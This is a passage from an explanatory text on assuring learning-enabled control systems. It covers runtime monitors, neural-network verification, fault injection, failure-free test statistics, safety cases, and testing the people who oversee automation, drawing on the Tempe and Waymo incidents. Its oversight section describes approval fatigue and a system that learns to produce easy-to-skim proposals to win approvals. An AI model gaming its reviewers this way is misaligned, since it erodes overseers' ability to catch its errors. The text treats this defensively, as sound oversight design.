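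An early prototype of ACAS Xu, a collision avoidance system for uncrewed aircraft, shows how much random simulation can miss. It used 45 neural networks to advise an aircraft when to turn. In *Neural Network Compression of ACAS Xu Early Prototype is Unsafe*, Bak and Tran (2022) worked backwards from near-collisions, in which the two aircraft came within 500 feet of each other. Even assuming perfect sensors and another aircraft that flew straight, they usually found a near-collision in less than a minute. In one case, the system turned its aircraft back into the other's path.

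They also ran 100 batches of 1.5 million random simulations. When the aircraft were converging vertically, the simulations produced an average of only 0.07 near-collisions per batch. The fastest protected aircraft in any of these near-collisions was flying at 343 feet per second, whereas the backward method found one at 964 feet per second.

Bak and Tran then proved that the system was safe when the protected aircraft flew at 1,000 to 1,200 feet per second. The proof took 32 minutes and covered 3.7 million cases. It applies to a version of the system that rounds its inputs before the networks use them, and the proof checks the distance between the aircraft only once a second. A manufacturer relying on the proof would have to build the rounding into the product and separately rule out near-collisions between the checks.

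### A learned driver that passed its simulations

The main experiment by Prebet and colleagues combined proof, simulation and analysis of a neural network. The network drove a simulated car behind another in a single lane, choosing whether to brake, coast or accelerate. The researchers first proved a rule for the monitor. Roughly, the rule allows an action only if the network's car could still stop in time afterwards, even if the car ahead braked as hard as possible and the network's car had only its guaranteed minimum braking.

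When the car ahead braked hard, the first network crashed in 996 of 1,000 runs without the monitor and in none with it. Emergency stops had been rare in the network's simulated training, so the researchers trained a second network with many more of them, which had no crashes in 1,000 runs.

They then checked the second network against the rule for every situation in the model. After 1.9 hours, the analysis had found 11,059 regions of inputs in which the network chose an unsafe action. Simulations starting from these regions produced 4,852 crashes in ordinary traffic and 8,713 when the car ahead braked. The 1,000 clean runs had not started from such situations.

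The proof also covered only one lane and assumed accurate measurements of position and speed. It applied to the written specification, which the simulator did not follow. In the simulator's original configuration, the "brake" command only lowered the car's target speed, so a car travelling at 10 metres per second would still accelerate when braking cut its target from 20 to 15. The researchers had to change this setting before they could verify anything.

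In 221 of the crash cases, the simulated car crashed despite braking fully, which the proof had ruled out. The simulator's coarse time steps caused these crashes, which disappeared with finer steps. Engineers therefore need to compare the model, the simulator and the real machine with one another before relying on any of them.

### Fault injection, hardware in the loop and shadow running

In *fault injection*, engineers deliberately break parts of the system to see whether the protection still works. They might freeze the heater's flow reading, delay its messages, jam the valve, corrupt the stored menu or make the adapting part write forbidden gains. They should inject each fault at several moments, because a frozen reading may be harmless when the temperature is steady but dangerous when it is rising. The number of possible combinations limits how many they can test, since just twenty faults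 make 190 pairs and 1,140 groups of three.

The tests should cover every limit, not just the most obvious one. *Mission-Level Runtime Assurance Framework for Autonomous Driving* (2026) injected random faults into a simulated car's high-level commands and found that low-level protection alone did not keep the car on its mission. Similarly, if a fault changed the heater's setpoint to 40 °C, the cut-out would not trip, even though the water might be too cool to control bacteria.

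Engineers should also record how well the system does its job under stress. In *Hierarchical Reinforcement Learning with Runtime Safety Shielding for Power Grid Operation*, Malik (2026) found in simulation that ordinary learned controllers were brittle under stress, while methods that only enforced safety were too conservative.

A *hardware-in-the-loop* test connects the real electronics to a computer that simulates the rest of the machine. For the heater, the computer generates the thermometer's signal and responds to the controller's commands. Engineers can simulate water warming at 2 °C per second and measure how long the cut-out takes to open its relay. The test can reveal slow processors, mismatched units and wiring mistakes. The valve and heating element need separate tests if they are not connected.

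The protection eventually has to work on the real machine. *Safety Guardrails in the Sky* (2026) reports F-16 flight tests of a safety filter that kept a human pilot within limits on acceleration, altitude and location. The tests are good evidence that such a filter can run on a fast jet. Like the record of ground collision avoidance, they are weaker evidence that it can keep learning software within limits.

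Engineers learn more from *shadow running* a monitor than from shadow running a new set of gains, because they can count the monitor's false alarms while the existing controller runs the heater. Four false alarms in 1,000 hours would mean about 35 unnecessary handovers a year.

### Why the enforcement layer is easier to verify

Engineers can verify the heater's cut-out once, because it only compares one reading with one number and doesn't change when the heater adapts. A neural network is harder to verify because it may have thousands of weights, and engineers would have to repeat the work each time the network changes.

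Troubitsyna and colleagues considered formal modelling of neural networks unlikely to become feasible and recommended modelling the monitors and safety wrappers instead. The highway study shows that it is feasible for very small networks. Its second network had only two layers of 16 neurons, and analysis time grows exponentially with network size. *A Survey on the Verification of Reinforcement Learning Policies* (2026) describes the same tension between strong guarantees and manageable computation.

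Engineers also have to confirm that an enforcement layer actually enforces the limit. Penalties during training only discourage violations. *From PID to Reinforcement Learning in Building HVAC Control* (2026) cites a power-system example in which a layer that corrected infeasible commands still left voltages outside their limits by up to about 1 per cent of the nominal value. The layer could not give a hard guarantee without a fallback.

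The enforcement layer can also be complex. In *Run-Time Assurance Architecture for Learning-Enabled Systems*, Cofer (2020) asks whether engineers can build monitors and backups that are easier to verify than the learned component. Cofer's taxiing demonstration used separate monitors based on satellite positioning, computer vision and inertial sensors, plus software to choose among them. A car's monitor that has to recognise pedestrians might be as hard to verify as the driving software.

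Even with a simple cut-out, the safety argument depends on assumptions about the equipment around it. Each needs its own evidence:

| Assumption | What could make it false | How to check it |
|---|---|---|
| Water warms by at most 2 °C per second | A larger element or less water in the tank | Measure it at full power with the flow stopped |
| The cut-out takes effect within 1.5 seconds | A worn valve | Time it on the real heater |
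| The thermometer is accurate to 1 °C | Drift | Compare it with a reference thermometer |
| The adapting part cannot impair the cut-out | A shared power supply or network | Inspect the wiring and inject faults |

Dividing the argument this way also helps with updates. According to *Assuring Learning-Enabled Cyber-Physical Systems with Foundation Models*, engineers who change a learned component may not need to re-verify the whole system if they can show that the new version meets the same obligations to the rest of the system. For the heater, one such obligation is to command no more than 70 kW.

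### How many failure-free hours are enough

Testing can also support a claim about how often the system fails. If failures occur independently at a constant rate $\lambda$, the chance of seeing none in $n$ hours is $e^{-\lambda n}$. This chance is 5 per cent when

$$\lambda = \frac{\ln 20}{n} \approx \frac{3}{n}.$$

That value is the 95 per cent upper bound on the failure rate. If the true rate were higher, a test of this length would have less than a 1 in 20 chance of finishing without a failure.

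To show that the heater fails less than once in 10,000 hours, engineers need about 30,000 failure-free hours. That would take one heater almost three and a half years, or 30 heaters about six weeks. If one failure occurs, they need about 47,000 hours in total. A target of one failure in a billion hours would need three billion failure-free hours, so testing alone cannot show that it has been met.

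The same rule works for tests counted in runs or trips. The highway network's 1,000 crash-free runs support a crash rate below 0.3 per cent per run, but only for starting situations chosen in the same way. To show that a cut-out fails at most once in 100 trips, engineers need about 300 test trips without a failure.

The assumption that test outcomes are independent is often false. Running thirty heaters on the same water main during a mild month produces many hours of operation but hardly any evidence about how they handle cold inflow. *Demonstrating Software Reliability using Possibly Correlated Tests* (Salako and Zhao, 2022) presents a way to assess reliability when one test's outcome may be linked to the next.

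### What an adaptation does to the evidence

According to *Safety Case Templates for Autonomous Systems* (2021), test hours count towards a reliability claim only if the tests used the same version of the software. A heater that adopts entirely new gains twice a day never accumulates more than 12 hours on one version. Twelve hours without a failure support only the claim that the heater fails at most once every four hours on average, which is too weak to be useful.

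If the heater chooses from a fixed menu, engineers can count the hours for each option separately. Suppose it runs for 30,000 hours without failure and spends 5 per cent of that time on option 9. The bound for the whole trial is one failure in 10,000 hours, but option 9 has run for only 1,500 hours, so its bound is one failure in 500 hours.

Engineers could instead count all the hours as a test of the whole adapting heater. This is reasonable if future adaptations and operating conditions resemble those in the trial, but a learning system may gradually move into settings it never used in the trial. Evidence about the reliability of a separate cut-out usually remains valid after the heater adapts.

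*Conservative Bayesian inference* lets an assessor reuse some of the older evidence. The assessor states a limited prior belief, such as 90 per cent confidence that the failure rate is below some value. The calculation then uses the least favourable assumptions consistent with that belief. *Reusing Operational Evidence After Context Changes* (2026) applies the method to self-driving cars tested in autumn and winter and then used in spring and summer. The earlier driving can reduce the new testing needed if the assessor has good reason to believe that failure is no more likely in the new conditions.

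The result is only as reliable as that belief. An engineer might justify it for a change that only lowers the heater's maximum power, but probably not for a new neural network. When the belief is poorly supported, a small release is safer. *The Impact of Operational-Data Fidelity when Assessing Safety-Critical Autonomous-Vehicle Software* (2026) describes staged deployment, in which operators limit the early risk and expand the deployment as evidence of safe operation accumulates.

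### Putting the results into a safety case

The safety case connects these results to a claim about safety. Many engineers draw it in *goal structuring notation*, a tree in which goals are claims, strategies explain how smaller claims support a larger one, and solutions are the evidence. A short tree for a heater with a cut-out might look like this:

- **Goal 1:** The outflow stays above 90 °C for more than 2 seconds at most once in 1,000 years.
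  - *Context:* Inflow is between 1 and 20 °C, and heating power is at most 70 kW.
  - *Strategy:* Multiply how often the cut-out has to act by how often it fails.
  - **Goal 2:** The cut-out has to act at most once in ten years.
    - *Solution:* 30 heater-years of trials in which it never had to.
  - **Goal 3:** The cut-out fails at most once in 100 times.
    - **Goal 3.1:** The trip point is low enough.
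      - *Solution:* The trip-point calculation and the measurements behind it.
    - **Goal 3.2:** The adapting part cannot impair the cut-out.
      - *Solution:* The wiring inspection and fault injection results.
    - **Goal 3.3:** The parts work when needed.
      - *Solution:* 300 test trips without a failure.

The tree helps show that Goal 2 is the weak point, because it depends on the gains in use. If new gains made the cut-out act once a year, engineers could still meet Goal 1 only by showing that the cut-out fails at most once in 1,000 times, which takes about 3,000 test trips. Because either statistical bound could be wrong, the two together give at least 90 per cent confidence rather than 95.

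An argument can be drawn as a tree and still be unsound. *A Scalable Framework for Safety Assurance of Self-Driving Vehicles* (2025) notes that the notation presents arguments well and can expose gaps, but that it does not address the process of assurance behind them. The type of adaptation also affects what the case must contain.

For autonomous vehicles and similar products, the standard UL 4600 sets out what a safety case should cover. It requires a case for the system's whole life cycle (McGeorge and Glomsrud, 2025, *A modular risk concept for complex systems*) and provides criteria for judging whether the case is acceptable (*Toward a Harmonized Approach*, 2025). *Re-imagining ISO 26262 in the Age of Autonomous Vehicles* (2026) describes UL 4600 as non-prescriptive, with an emphasis on evidence-based arguments that cover matters such as how well the fallback performs. A manufacturer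 can therefore choose its own monitors and backups but has to argue that they are good enough.

### Arguing from doubts

People who have to show that a system is safe tend to look for evidence that it is. Nancy Leveson, who developed STPA, has criticised safety cases for encouraging this confirmation bias. In 2006, a British Nimrod aircraft that had a safety case caught fire and exploded, killing 14 people. The official review found that those preparing the case had widely assumed the aircraft was safe anyway, because the type had flown for about 30 years.

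One response is *eliminative argumentation*, in which engineers list reasons to doubt each claim and try to remove them. *Evaluating the Effectiveness of GPT-4 Turbo in Creating Defeaters for Assurance Cases* (2024) describes three kinds of doubt, or "defeaters". For the heater's cut-out, they might be:

- **The claim may be false** (rebutting): scale could jam the valve.
- **The evidence may be unreliable** (undermining): the technician may have used a faulty reference thermometer.
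- **The conclusion may not follow** (undercutting): 300 trips with a new valve say little about a ten-year-old one.

Engineers can answer the last doubt by testing old valves, or by narrowing the claim and replacing each valve after five years. *Assessing confidence in frontier AI safety cases* (2025) explains that in Assurance 2.0, a method for building such cases, a case remains incomplete until the team has dismissed each doubt or accepted it as a remaining risk.

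*A Taxonomy of Real-World Defeaters in Safety Assurance Cases* (2025) lists as a fallacy the common argument that a drone is safe because its last 100 flights went well. By the 3/n rule, 100 flights without a failure are compatible with a failure rate of up to 3 per cent per flight.

Listing doubts can also become a formality. *Defeater Cards* (2026) warns of doubts that serve mainly to inflate confidence, and recommends recording why the team raised or dismissed each one so that reviewers can check the reasoning. It helps if someone outside the project raises some of the doubts, since a team can easily list only ones it has already answered.

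Teams are especially likely to overlook doubts about the people and organisations around a machine. In *Assurance of AI and autonomous technology in complex environments*, Preston, Sujan and Habli (2025) reviewed 22 demonstration projects and found that only one had used a method to understand the wider work system. For the heater, a team might overlook the possibility that a caretaker, tired of complaints about cold showers, will disconnect the cut-out.

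## Testing whether people can carry out the roles given to them

A safety case may rely on people as well as equipment. If it relies on an engineer to reject unsafe gains, the engineer is part of the heater's protection. The team needs to know how often the engineer will miss unsafe gains, just as it needs to know how often the cut-out's valve will stick. It can learn the engineer's miss rate from a test, but not from a job description.

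Each role fails in its own way and needs its own measurements:

| Role | Typical failure | What to measure |
|---|---|---|
| Watching and taking over | Noticing too late | Time from the event to an effective response |
| Approving | Accepting a wrong proposal | Share of wrong proposals caught, and of good ones rejected |
| Remote assistance | A late or wrong answer | Waiting time at peak demand, and correctness |
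| Setting goals and limits | Permitting something unwanted | Unwanted options that the limits allow |

*The Oversight Fallacy* (Passi and Singh, 2026) likewise distinguishes between steering an AI agent, monitoring it in real time and auditing its work afterwards.

### Watching and taking over

On 18 March 2018, a test car operated by Uber killed a woman who was pushing a bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona. The car was driving itself, and an operator sat behind the wheel to watch the road and take over in an emergency. The US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) investigated. Its summary, *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian*, gives the probable cause as the operator's failure to monitor the road because of a mobile phone. The full NTSB report includes a detailed timeline:

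| Seconds before impact | Event |
|---|---|
| 6 | The operator looks down |
| 5.6 | The car's radar first detects the woman but classifies her as a vehicle |
| 3.9 | The car leaves a curve, and an attentive driver would now have her in view |
| 1.2 | The system recognises an emergency and holds back its brakes for one second, without an alert |
| About 1 | The operator looks up |
| 0.2 | An alert sounds |
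| 0.02 | The operator starts to steer |

The operator braked 0.7 seconds after the impact. According to the NTSB, a driver who braked fully within 1.9 seconds of leaving the curve could have stopped in time.

The operator was well qualified on paper, with three weeks of training, 73 earlier runs of the route in autonomous mode and a recent reward for performance, but none of that measured attention. While the car was moving, the operator spent 34 per cent of the time looking down towards where the phone was. On the previous lap, one look lasted 26.5 seconds on the same stretch of road, with no consequences. Uber had a camera on the operator, but supervisors told investigators that they rarely reviewed the recordings. A supervisor who checked ten random moments from this trip would, on average, have found the operator looking down in three or four of them.

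The design also gave the operator very little time. Uber's system delayed braking for a second so that it could rule out a false alarm or the operator could take over. Earlier in the trip, the operator had taken control three seconds after the system warned that it was about to disengage. That was not an emergency, and people may react faster in one. But even if the alert had sounded as soon as the system recognised the danger, a three-second response would have come almost two seconds too late, so the arrangement could work only if the operator was already watching the woman.

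The car's factory-fitted emergency braking might have done better than a person in those last seconds, but Uber had switched it off to avoid interference between radars. Volvo, which made the car, later simulated 20 variations of the woman's movements, assuming ideal sensors. The factory system avoided the collision in 17 of them and cut the impact speed to below 16 km/h in the other three. Uber kept the system on when it resumed testing.

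This is only one operator's behaviour, but it fits a long line of research. The NTSB cites studies in air traffic control and simulated industrial plants of *automation complacency*, the poor monitoring that develops when people watch a machine that usually works. People are worse at detecting failures when failures are rare, so supervisors tend to be less attentive when a system is more reliable. The NTSB describes people in general as very poor at monitoring of this kind, although *complacency* may sound like a personal fault. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) makes the same point about supervisors who step in only for exceptions, citing a 1997 paper by Parasuraman and Riley on how vigilance decays.

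A takeover test has to include long uneventful periods. If a driver knows that an emergency will come in the next five minutes, the test measures reaction time but not whether the driver would have been watching.

### Approving proposals

Unlike someone watching for a rare event, an approver gets a steady flow of proposals and may start accepting them out of habit. *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi, 2026) reviews several reasons for this. Under *automation bias*, people accept a system's suggestion even when it is wrong. *Anchoring* makes people more likely to agree with a suggestion they see before forming their own view. People who face a stream of requests also develop "approval fatigue" and stop looking closely at what they approve.

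Experts can also trust a system too much. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* describes a 2020 study in which dermatologists became less accurate when an AI showed them a wrong answer. Mitchell and colleagues report that experienced programmers who supervise coding agents treat an agent's plan as a reliable guide to what it will do, and assume that code is correct if it passes its tests. An engineer reviewing new gains could make the same mistake by trusting the heater's prediction of the peak temperature.

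Findings about dermatologists and programmers are a poor guide to how often a grid, rail or air traffic controller would accept bad advice. The air traffic study that the NTSB cites dates from 2001, long before today's AI advice. A designer who needs to know how often controllers in a particular control room accept bad advice will probably need to measure it there.

That figure matters because even a fairly good approver lets errors through. Suppose an operator reviews $N = 200$ proposals a shift, a fraction $p = 0.01$ of them are wrong, and the operator notices a fraction $c = 0.6$ of the wrong ones. The number of wrong actions that go ahead is

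$$N\,p\,(1-c) = 200 \times 0.01 \times 0.4 = 0.8 \text{ per shift}.$$

With three shifts a day, that is 876 a year. The operator will also reject some good proposals. If the operator rejects 2 per cent of the other 198, that is about four good proposals a shift, compared with only 1.2 wrong ones. An operator who is repeatedly told that a rejection was mistaken may well become reluctant to reject anything.

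The same sum shows what happens when the system improves but its approver pays less attention:

| System and approver | Wrong proposals per shift | Share caught | Caught | Let through |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original system | 2 | 60% | 1.2 | 0.8 |
| Ten times fewer errors, same attention | 0.2 | 60% | 0.12 | 0.08 |
| Ten times fewer errors, less attention | 0.2 | 20% | 0.04 | 0.16 |

In this example, fewer wrong actions go ahead after the system improves, even though the approver has become complacent. But the approver now contributes very little, and a safety case that still assumed a 60 per cent catch rate would understate the errors that get through by half. A team therefore has to repeat the measurement after improving the system.

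### Remote assistance for robotaxis

Robotaxi companies use a mixture of approval and advice. The car drives itself and contacts a person in a remote office when it is uncertain how to proceed. In February 2026, US Senator Edward Markey asked seven companies how this works. None of them would disclose how often their cars request help, according to his office's report, *Remote Back Seat Operators*.

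The companies disclosed more about staffing. Waymo replied that about 70 assistants are on duty at any time for more than 3,000 cars, or roughly one for every 43. The assistants do not watch the cars continuously, and they usually handle each request in seconds. Waymo adds that the cars resolve the vast majority of requests themselves before anyone answers. Tesla's assistants can, as a last resort, drive a car at up to 10 mph (16 km/h). Aurora (2026) lets its assistants only advise its driverless trucks, and requires that a truck stay safe if nobody replies, for example by pulling off the motorway.

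The companies, except Aurora and Tesla, also gave figures for transmission delays, which the Office of Senator Edward J. Markey criticised for varying widely. Average one-way delays ranged from about 100 milliseconds at May Mobility to 300 milliseconds from vehicle to assistant at Motional. These delays matter a great deal when a person drives the car remotely. When the person only gives advice, the time they take to become free, understand the scene and answer is usually much longer than the transmission delay, so it is more important to measure.

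An average response time does not show whether people can keep up with a surge in requests, such as the one from Waymo's cars during a power cut in San Francisco on 20 December 2025. Waymo designed the cars to treat dark traffic lights as four-way stops, but they sometimes ask a person to confirm that it is safe to go. In a filing to California's utilities regulator, Waymo (2026) reported that 829 of its cars operated in the affected area between noon and 11 pm. There were no notable problems for the first few hours, but at about 5 pm requests rose well above their usual level and answers slowed. Some cars waited at dark junctions, adding to the congestion, and Waymo suspended its service at about 5:55 pm.

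The cars made 1,593 stops of two minutes or more, including stops caused by ordinary traffic. Over 96 per cent ended with the car driving on by itself. Waymo's *Autonomously navigating the real world* (2025) reports that the cars also crossed more than 7,000 dark signals that day. The San Francisco County Transportation Authority (SFCTA) described over 1,500 stalled robotaxis, but it appears to have counted stops as cars. It also reported that people had to retrieve at least 63 cars, and that one car delayed an ambulance for 40 minutes.

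Staff on Waymo's hotline for emergency services also fell behind. City dispatchers called it 31 times and spent long periods on hold, according to KTVU's *Waymo faces scrutiny in San Francisco over past failures*. Philip Koopman, an expert on self-driving safety, told Fortune (2025) that the event looked like an "operational management failure" rather than a fault in the cars' software.

A rough calculation shows how easily this can happen. If each request takes 30 seconds, 70 assistants can answer 8,400 an hour, which is fewer than three per car for a fleet of 3,000. That may be enough on a normal day, but during a blackout a car could reach three junctions without working traffic lights within minutes. Waiting for an answer is also much safer for one car at one junction than for hundreds of cars across a city. A test of remote assistance should therefore include an event that makes many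 machines request help at once, and should measure the longest waits as well as the average.

Fast answers can also be wrong. On 12 January 2026, a Waymo car in Austin, Texas, correctly stopped for a school bus that was picking up children with its red lights flashing and stop arms out. The car prompted a remote assistant to say whether this was a school bus with active signals. The assistant answered "No", and the car drove past, according to the preliminary findings in NTSB's *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Passed School Bus Loading Student Passengers* (2026). Five other vehicles also passed the bus, and nobody was hurt.

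The Office of Senator Edward J. Markey asked whether the assistant lacked a US driving licence or had a slow connection. The NTSB placed the assistant in Michigan, so Waymo's use of staff in the Philippines was not the cause. The design is more troubling, because the companies had told the senator that their cars would ignore dangerous advice, but this car was already behaving correctly and changed its behaviour because of one wrong word from the assistant.

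Waymo says in its reply that it certifies its assistants for each type of request, renews the certification every six months, and checks correctness and handling time. Tesla audits a selection of its assistants' sessions every week. But neither company's letter gives the results, so outsiders cannot tell how often the assistants are wrong.

### Setting goals and limits

A person who sets goals has plenty of time to think, but has to foresee how a system will pursue them. The Tempe car followed its limits exactly. To avoid violent reactions to false alarms, Uber's engineers had restricted how hard it could brake and allowed emergency braking only if it would prevent a collision. As a result, when a collision was unavoidable, the car would not brake hard to make it less severe. The engineers had also not provided for pedestrians crossing outside a crosswalk, although Uber's operators sometimes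 encountered such pedestrians and the operators' training covered them.

Waymo's rule for dark traffic signals had a similar gap. Asking for confirmation is cautious when one car does it, but the rule didn't cover a power cut across a whole district.

People can also choose a measure that stops matching what they want. Mitchell and colleagues warn that this can happen when developers treat a user's approval as evidence that an AI agent did well. The developers want actions that someone has checked carefully, but they measure how often someone clicks "approve".

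These cases show that skilled people can misstate a goal or overlook what a limit permits. They do not show how often this happens, and a team has no general error rate to use in a safety case. But it can test the people who will set its limits, for example by giving them a list of 20 possible behaviours and asking which ones the limits allow. For the heater, one behaviour might be a one-second burst at 98 °C, which the rule about 2 seconds above 90 °C permits. A program then works out the correct answers.

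A second method is to have the program search for the most extreme behaviour the limits allow, and ask the owner whether it is acceptable. If the owner is surprised, the limits need another clause. The owner should repeat this until several searches in a row produce no surprises. Including people who did not write the limits also helps, because the writers tend to read their intentions into the text.

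### A test protocol

A test of an approver, a supervisor or a remote assistant can follow the same outline:

1. **State the task.** Write down what the person has to notice, what they must do about it and how long they have. These requirements should come from the safety case.
2. **Set the pass marks beforehand**, for both time and correctness. Otherwise it is tempting to accept whatever the staff achieve.
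3. **Use the people who will do the job**, including new staff and the night shift. Developers know too much about how the system fails.
4. **Reproduce the work**, with a full-length shift, the usual number of requests and the usual interruptions. Include a surge and an absent colleague.
5. **Plant faults** without saying when. Some should be obvious and others subtle, such as a prediction based on an old flow reading.
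6. **Record the errors in both directions**, the time taken and what information the person looked at.
7. **Test silence.** Have the person fail to respond, and check that the system does what its designers intended.

Planted faults must not be able to cause harm. In an approval test, the software can block a planted proposal even if the operator accepts it. Dangerous takeover tests belong in a simulator or on a closed site.

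The pass mark depends on how much harm the owner can tolerate. Suppose the owner will accept one wrong approval in ten shifts, and the system makes two wrong proposals a shift. The operator must then catch at least 19 of every 20 wrong proposals, or 95 per cent. An operator with a lower true rate would have less than a 5 per cent chance of catching 59 planted faults in a row, because $0.95^{59} \approx 0.048$. A perfect score on 59 faults would support the claim that the operator catches at least 95 per cent.

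At two planted faults a shift, the test takes 30 shifts. Planting 20 a shift would be faster, but people detect failures better when failures are common, so the result would overstate how well the operator detects them in normal work. Even two a shift doubles the rate at which this operator sees errors. Sharing the test among ten operators is a better way to save time, although each then sees only about six faults. An operator who catches only 80 per cent of faults would still have a 26 per cent chance of catching all six, so the result describes the group better than any one member.

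When people fail a test, the team should reconsider the design. If people cannot respond in time, more training will probably not help, and an automatic protection system should perform the function instead. If they respond in time but miss subtle faults, the team can change the display, reduce the number of requests or have software check for those faults first.

Some measurements of reviewers can continue while the system is in use. Mitchell and colleagues suggest planting known errors, which they call canaries, and giving reviewers who miss them a break, a different task or retraining. They would also watch for reviews that get shorter while the approval rate stays the same, and for reviewers who stop asking for more information when the stakes rise. They acknowledge that this is workplace surveillance, that managers could misuse the data, and that staff may learn to satisfy the measure.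 An operator who knows that managers track review time can wait before pressing the button, but it is harder to catch planted errors without doing the review.

### Remedies and the evidence for them

**Fewer and better-chosen requests.** After the power cut, Waymo added an alert for sudden rises in requests about dark signals, and a way to mark a district as blacked out so that cars there need to send fewer requests. The filing came only six weeks later, too soon to show how well this works in another large outage. Zoox, another robotaxi company, said in its reply to Senator Markey that it tracks how busy its assistants are and, if necessary, offers fewer cars to passengers.

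An automatic check can remove the more obvious errors before proposals reach the operator for approval. In the earlier example, if a change gate stops 80 per cent of the wrong proposals, 0.4 a shift reach the operator. If the operator catches 60 per cent of those, 0.16 a shift get through, down from 0.8 without the gate. The remaining errors may be harder to catch, but even if the operator catches only 40 per cent of them, 0.24 a shift get through, still far fewer than 0.8.

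The heater's engineer could choose a setting from the measurements before seeing what the heater proposes. Research on anchoring supports this, and the first choice also leaves a record for later review. The main drawback is the extra time. If each review takes three minutes instead of 90 seconds, 200 reviews take ten hours, which is longer than an ordinary shift, so the method is practical only for a few important decisions. Mitchell and colleagues also note early evidence that people may dislike systems designed to reduce over-reliance, so some will look for ways around the extra step.

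People lose skills they do not use, and an operator who has not tuned a heater for two years will find it hard to judge someone else's tuning. Mitchell and colleagues recommend that people regularly work without AI assistance and move between assisted and unassisted versions of a task. They base this on studies of skill loss, which are good evidence of the problem but do not show how much practice is enough. A plant could find out by testing staff one, three and six months after their last practice session.

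**Breaks and shift length.** Among the companies that replied to Senator Markey, Aurora uses 12-hour shifts with breaks, while Tesla's assistants typically do 7.5 hours of active work. Neither letter compares error rates early and late in a shift, a comparison that would show whether the longer shifts are a problem. The team can make it by spreading the test's planted faults over the whole shift.

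The approver should not benefit from the approval. A shift manager who receives a bonus for energy savings is a poor choice to approve controller gains that save energy but reduce the temperature margin.

### The critique of human oversight and the case for keeping people

Mitchell and colleagues argue that supervising an AI system gradually damages the abilities that supervision requires. As the system takes over more of the work, its supervisor practises less, knows less about the current situation and becomes used to agreeing with it. The supervisor is then least prepared for the rare, difficult cases that most need a person. Their argument develops what Lisanne Bainbridge called the irony of automation in 1983. The World Economic Forum's *The oversight paradox* (2026) similarly concludes that better-performing AI can weaken oversight.

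They also describe a feedback loop in systems that learn from approvals. If tired reviewers approve whatever is easy to skim, the system can learn to produce proposals that are easy to skim. Suppose the heater's engineer approves 90 per cent of proposals that include full measurements and 98 per cent of those with a one-line summary. An adapting part that counts approvals as successes will come to use the summary more often, although the engineer catches fewer errors that way. The designer can prevent this by keeping approvals out of the adapting part's objectives and fixing the format of the proposals.

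The paper answers three objections. The first is that people will adapt, as they did to search engines. The paper replies that judging a search result is much easier than following a plan while a machine carries it out, and that the systems are changing faster than people can adjust. The second is that better explanations and records will solve the problem. The paper replies that these help, but people rarely read them closely, explanations can mislead, and no display removes the fatigue of a long shift. The third is that well-aligned AI will make oversight unnecessary. The paper replies that nobody has demonstrated this, and that feedback from worn-out reviewers is a poor way to align a system.

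The finding that people monitor reliable machines badly rests on decades of research in several industries, but the claim that working with AI agents erodes critical thinking relies more on recent studies and on programmers' accounts of their own experience. One of these studies found reduced brain connectivity in people who wrote essays with a language model, which the paper calls initial evidence. Writing essays is very different from operating a water plant. A similar effect on plant operators is plausible, but its size is unknown, which is another reason to test staff repeatedly.

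Mitchell and colleagues argue that people are still needed, because nobody can list every failure of a flexible system beforehand and someone has to judge its actions while it runs. The accidents support this up to a point. In Tempe, the software never recognised the woman as a pedestrian, and the NTSB concluded that an attentive operator would probably have had time to avoid the collision or reduce its force. People and machines often fail in different ways, so even a mediocre approver can be useful. The operator who catches 60 per cent of errors still reduces uncaught errors from 2 a shift to 0.8.

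That benefit has to outweigh the errors that people introduce. De Lemos's argument that human involvement can do more harm than good applies to the school bus, where the car would have stayed put without the assistant's answer. How reliable a person needs to be depends on what their mistakes can cause. If the heater's engineer wrongly rejects new gains, the old ones stay in force and the water only heats a little more slowly. An assistant who can send a stopped car past a school bus needs a much higher pass mark, or the car should need a second, independent answer before it moves.

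## Keeping limits valid as the system and its surroundings change

A limit can become wrong after release even if nobody edits it. Suppose the water company lowers the pressure in the heater's supply main, so the inflow slows. The level in the tank settles lower, leaving 5.6 litres of water instead of 8.4. At full power with the flow stopped, that water warms by 3 °C per second instead of the 2 °C that engineers measured before release. By the earlier calculation, the trip point should fall from 86 °C to

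$$90 - 3 \times 1.5 - 1 = 84.5\ \text{°C}.$$

If the cut-out stays set at 86 °C, it could act too late. Normal operation would not reveal the problem, because the margin matters only when the water overheats, perhaps once in ten years. The yearly test would not reveal it either, because the cut-out still acts at 86 °C and within 1.5 seconds, as its specification requires.

The same change affects other limits, including the 81 °C handover to the backup controller, which was meant to keep the cut-out from tripping. With faster warming, the water temperature could rise by 5.25 °C after the handover instead of 3 °C, so the handover would have to happen at about 77 °C, below the usual setpoint of 80 °C. Capping the heating power at 46 kW would be better. This brings the fastest warming back to 2 °C per second, leaves the other limits unchanged, and still provides enough power to heat a flow of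 0.1 litres per second.

An adapting part can also hide a fault by compensating for it. As scale builds up, the heater responds more slowly, and the adapting part raises $K_i$ to keep meeting the 60-second goal. The time to reach the setpoint may stay at 55 seconds for two years while $K_i$ climbs from 0.1 to 0.19, just below its ceiling of 0.2. Engineers therefore need to track the settings as well as the results.

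### What to watch

A *safety performance indicator* is a quantity that people measure in service and compare with a threshold to check whether a claim in the safety case still holds. *Towards an Argument Pattern for the Use of Safety Performance Indicators* (Ratiu, Rohlinger and colleagues, 2024) explains that crossing the threshold is evidence against the claim, but that a claim can be false while its indicator looks normal. *Lagging* indicators count past failures, such as scalds, while *leading* indicators, such as time spent near the trip point, give warning beforehand. UL 4600 requires safety performance indicators for autonomous vehicles and does not accept lagging indicators alone.

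The heater might have these leading indicators, with invented thresholds:

| Indicator | What a rise may mean | Threshold | First response |
|---|---|---|---|
| Initial warming per extra kilowatt | Less water in the tank than engineers assumed | 10% above the value at release | Cap the heating power |
| Time within 2 °C of the trip point | Gains are too aggressive | 60 seconds in an hour | Return to option 1 |
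| Handovers to the backup | The adaptive controller is getting worse | 7 in a week | Stop adapting until an engineer has investigated |
| Inflow readings unlike those in the tests | The evidence no longer covers the conditions | 5% of a day's readings | Return to option 1 and test the new conditions |
| Operator overrides | The heater is missing something, or the operator misunderstands it | 3 in a month | Ask the operators why |

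The warming indicator would reveal the change in the tank while the water was still far from its limit. An extra 10 kW initially warms 8.4 litres by 0.28 °C per second and 5.6 litres by 0.43 °C per second. If the heater has a safety filter, engineers should count the filter's corrections the same way they count handovers.

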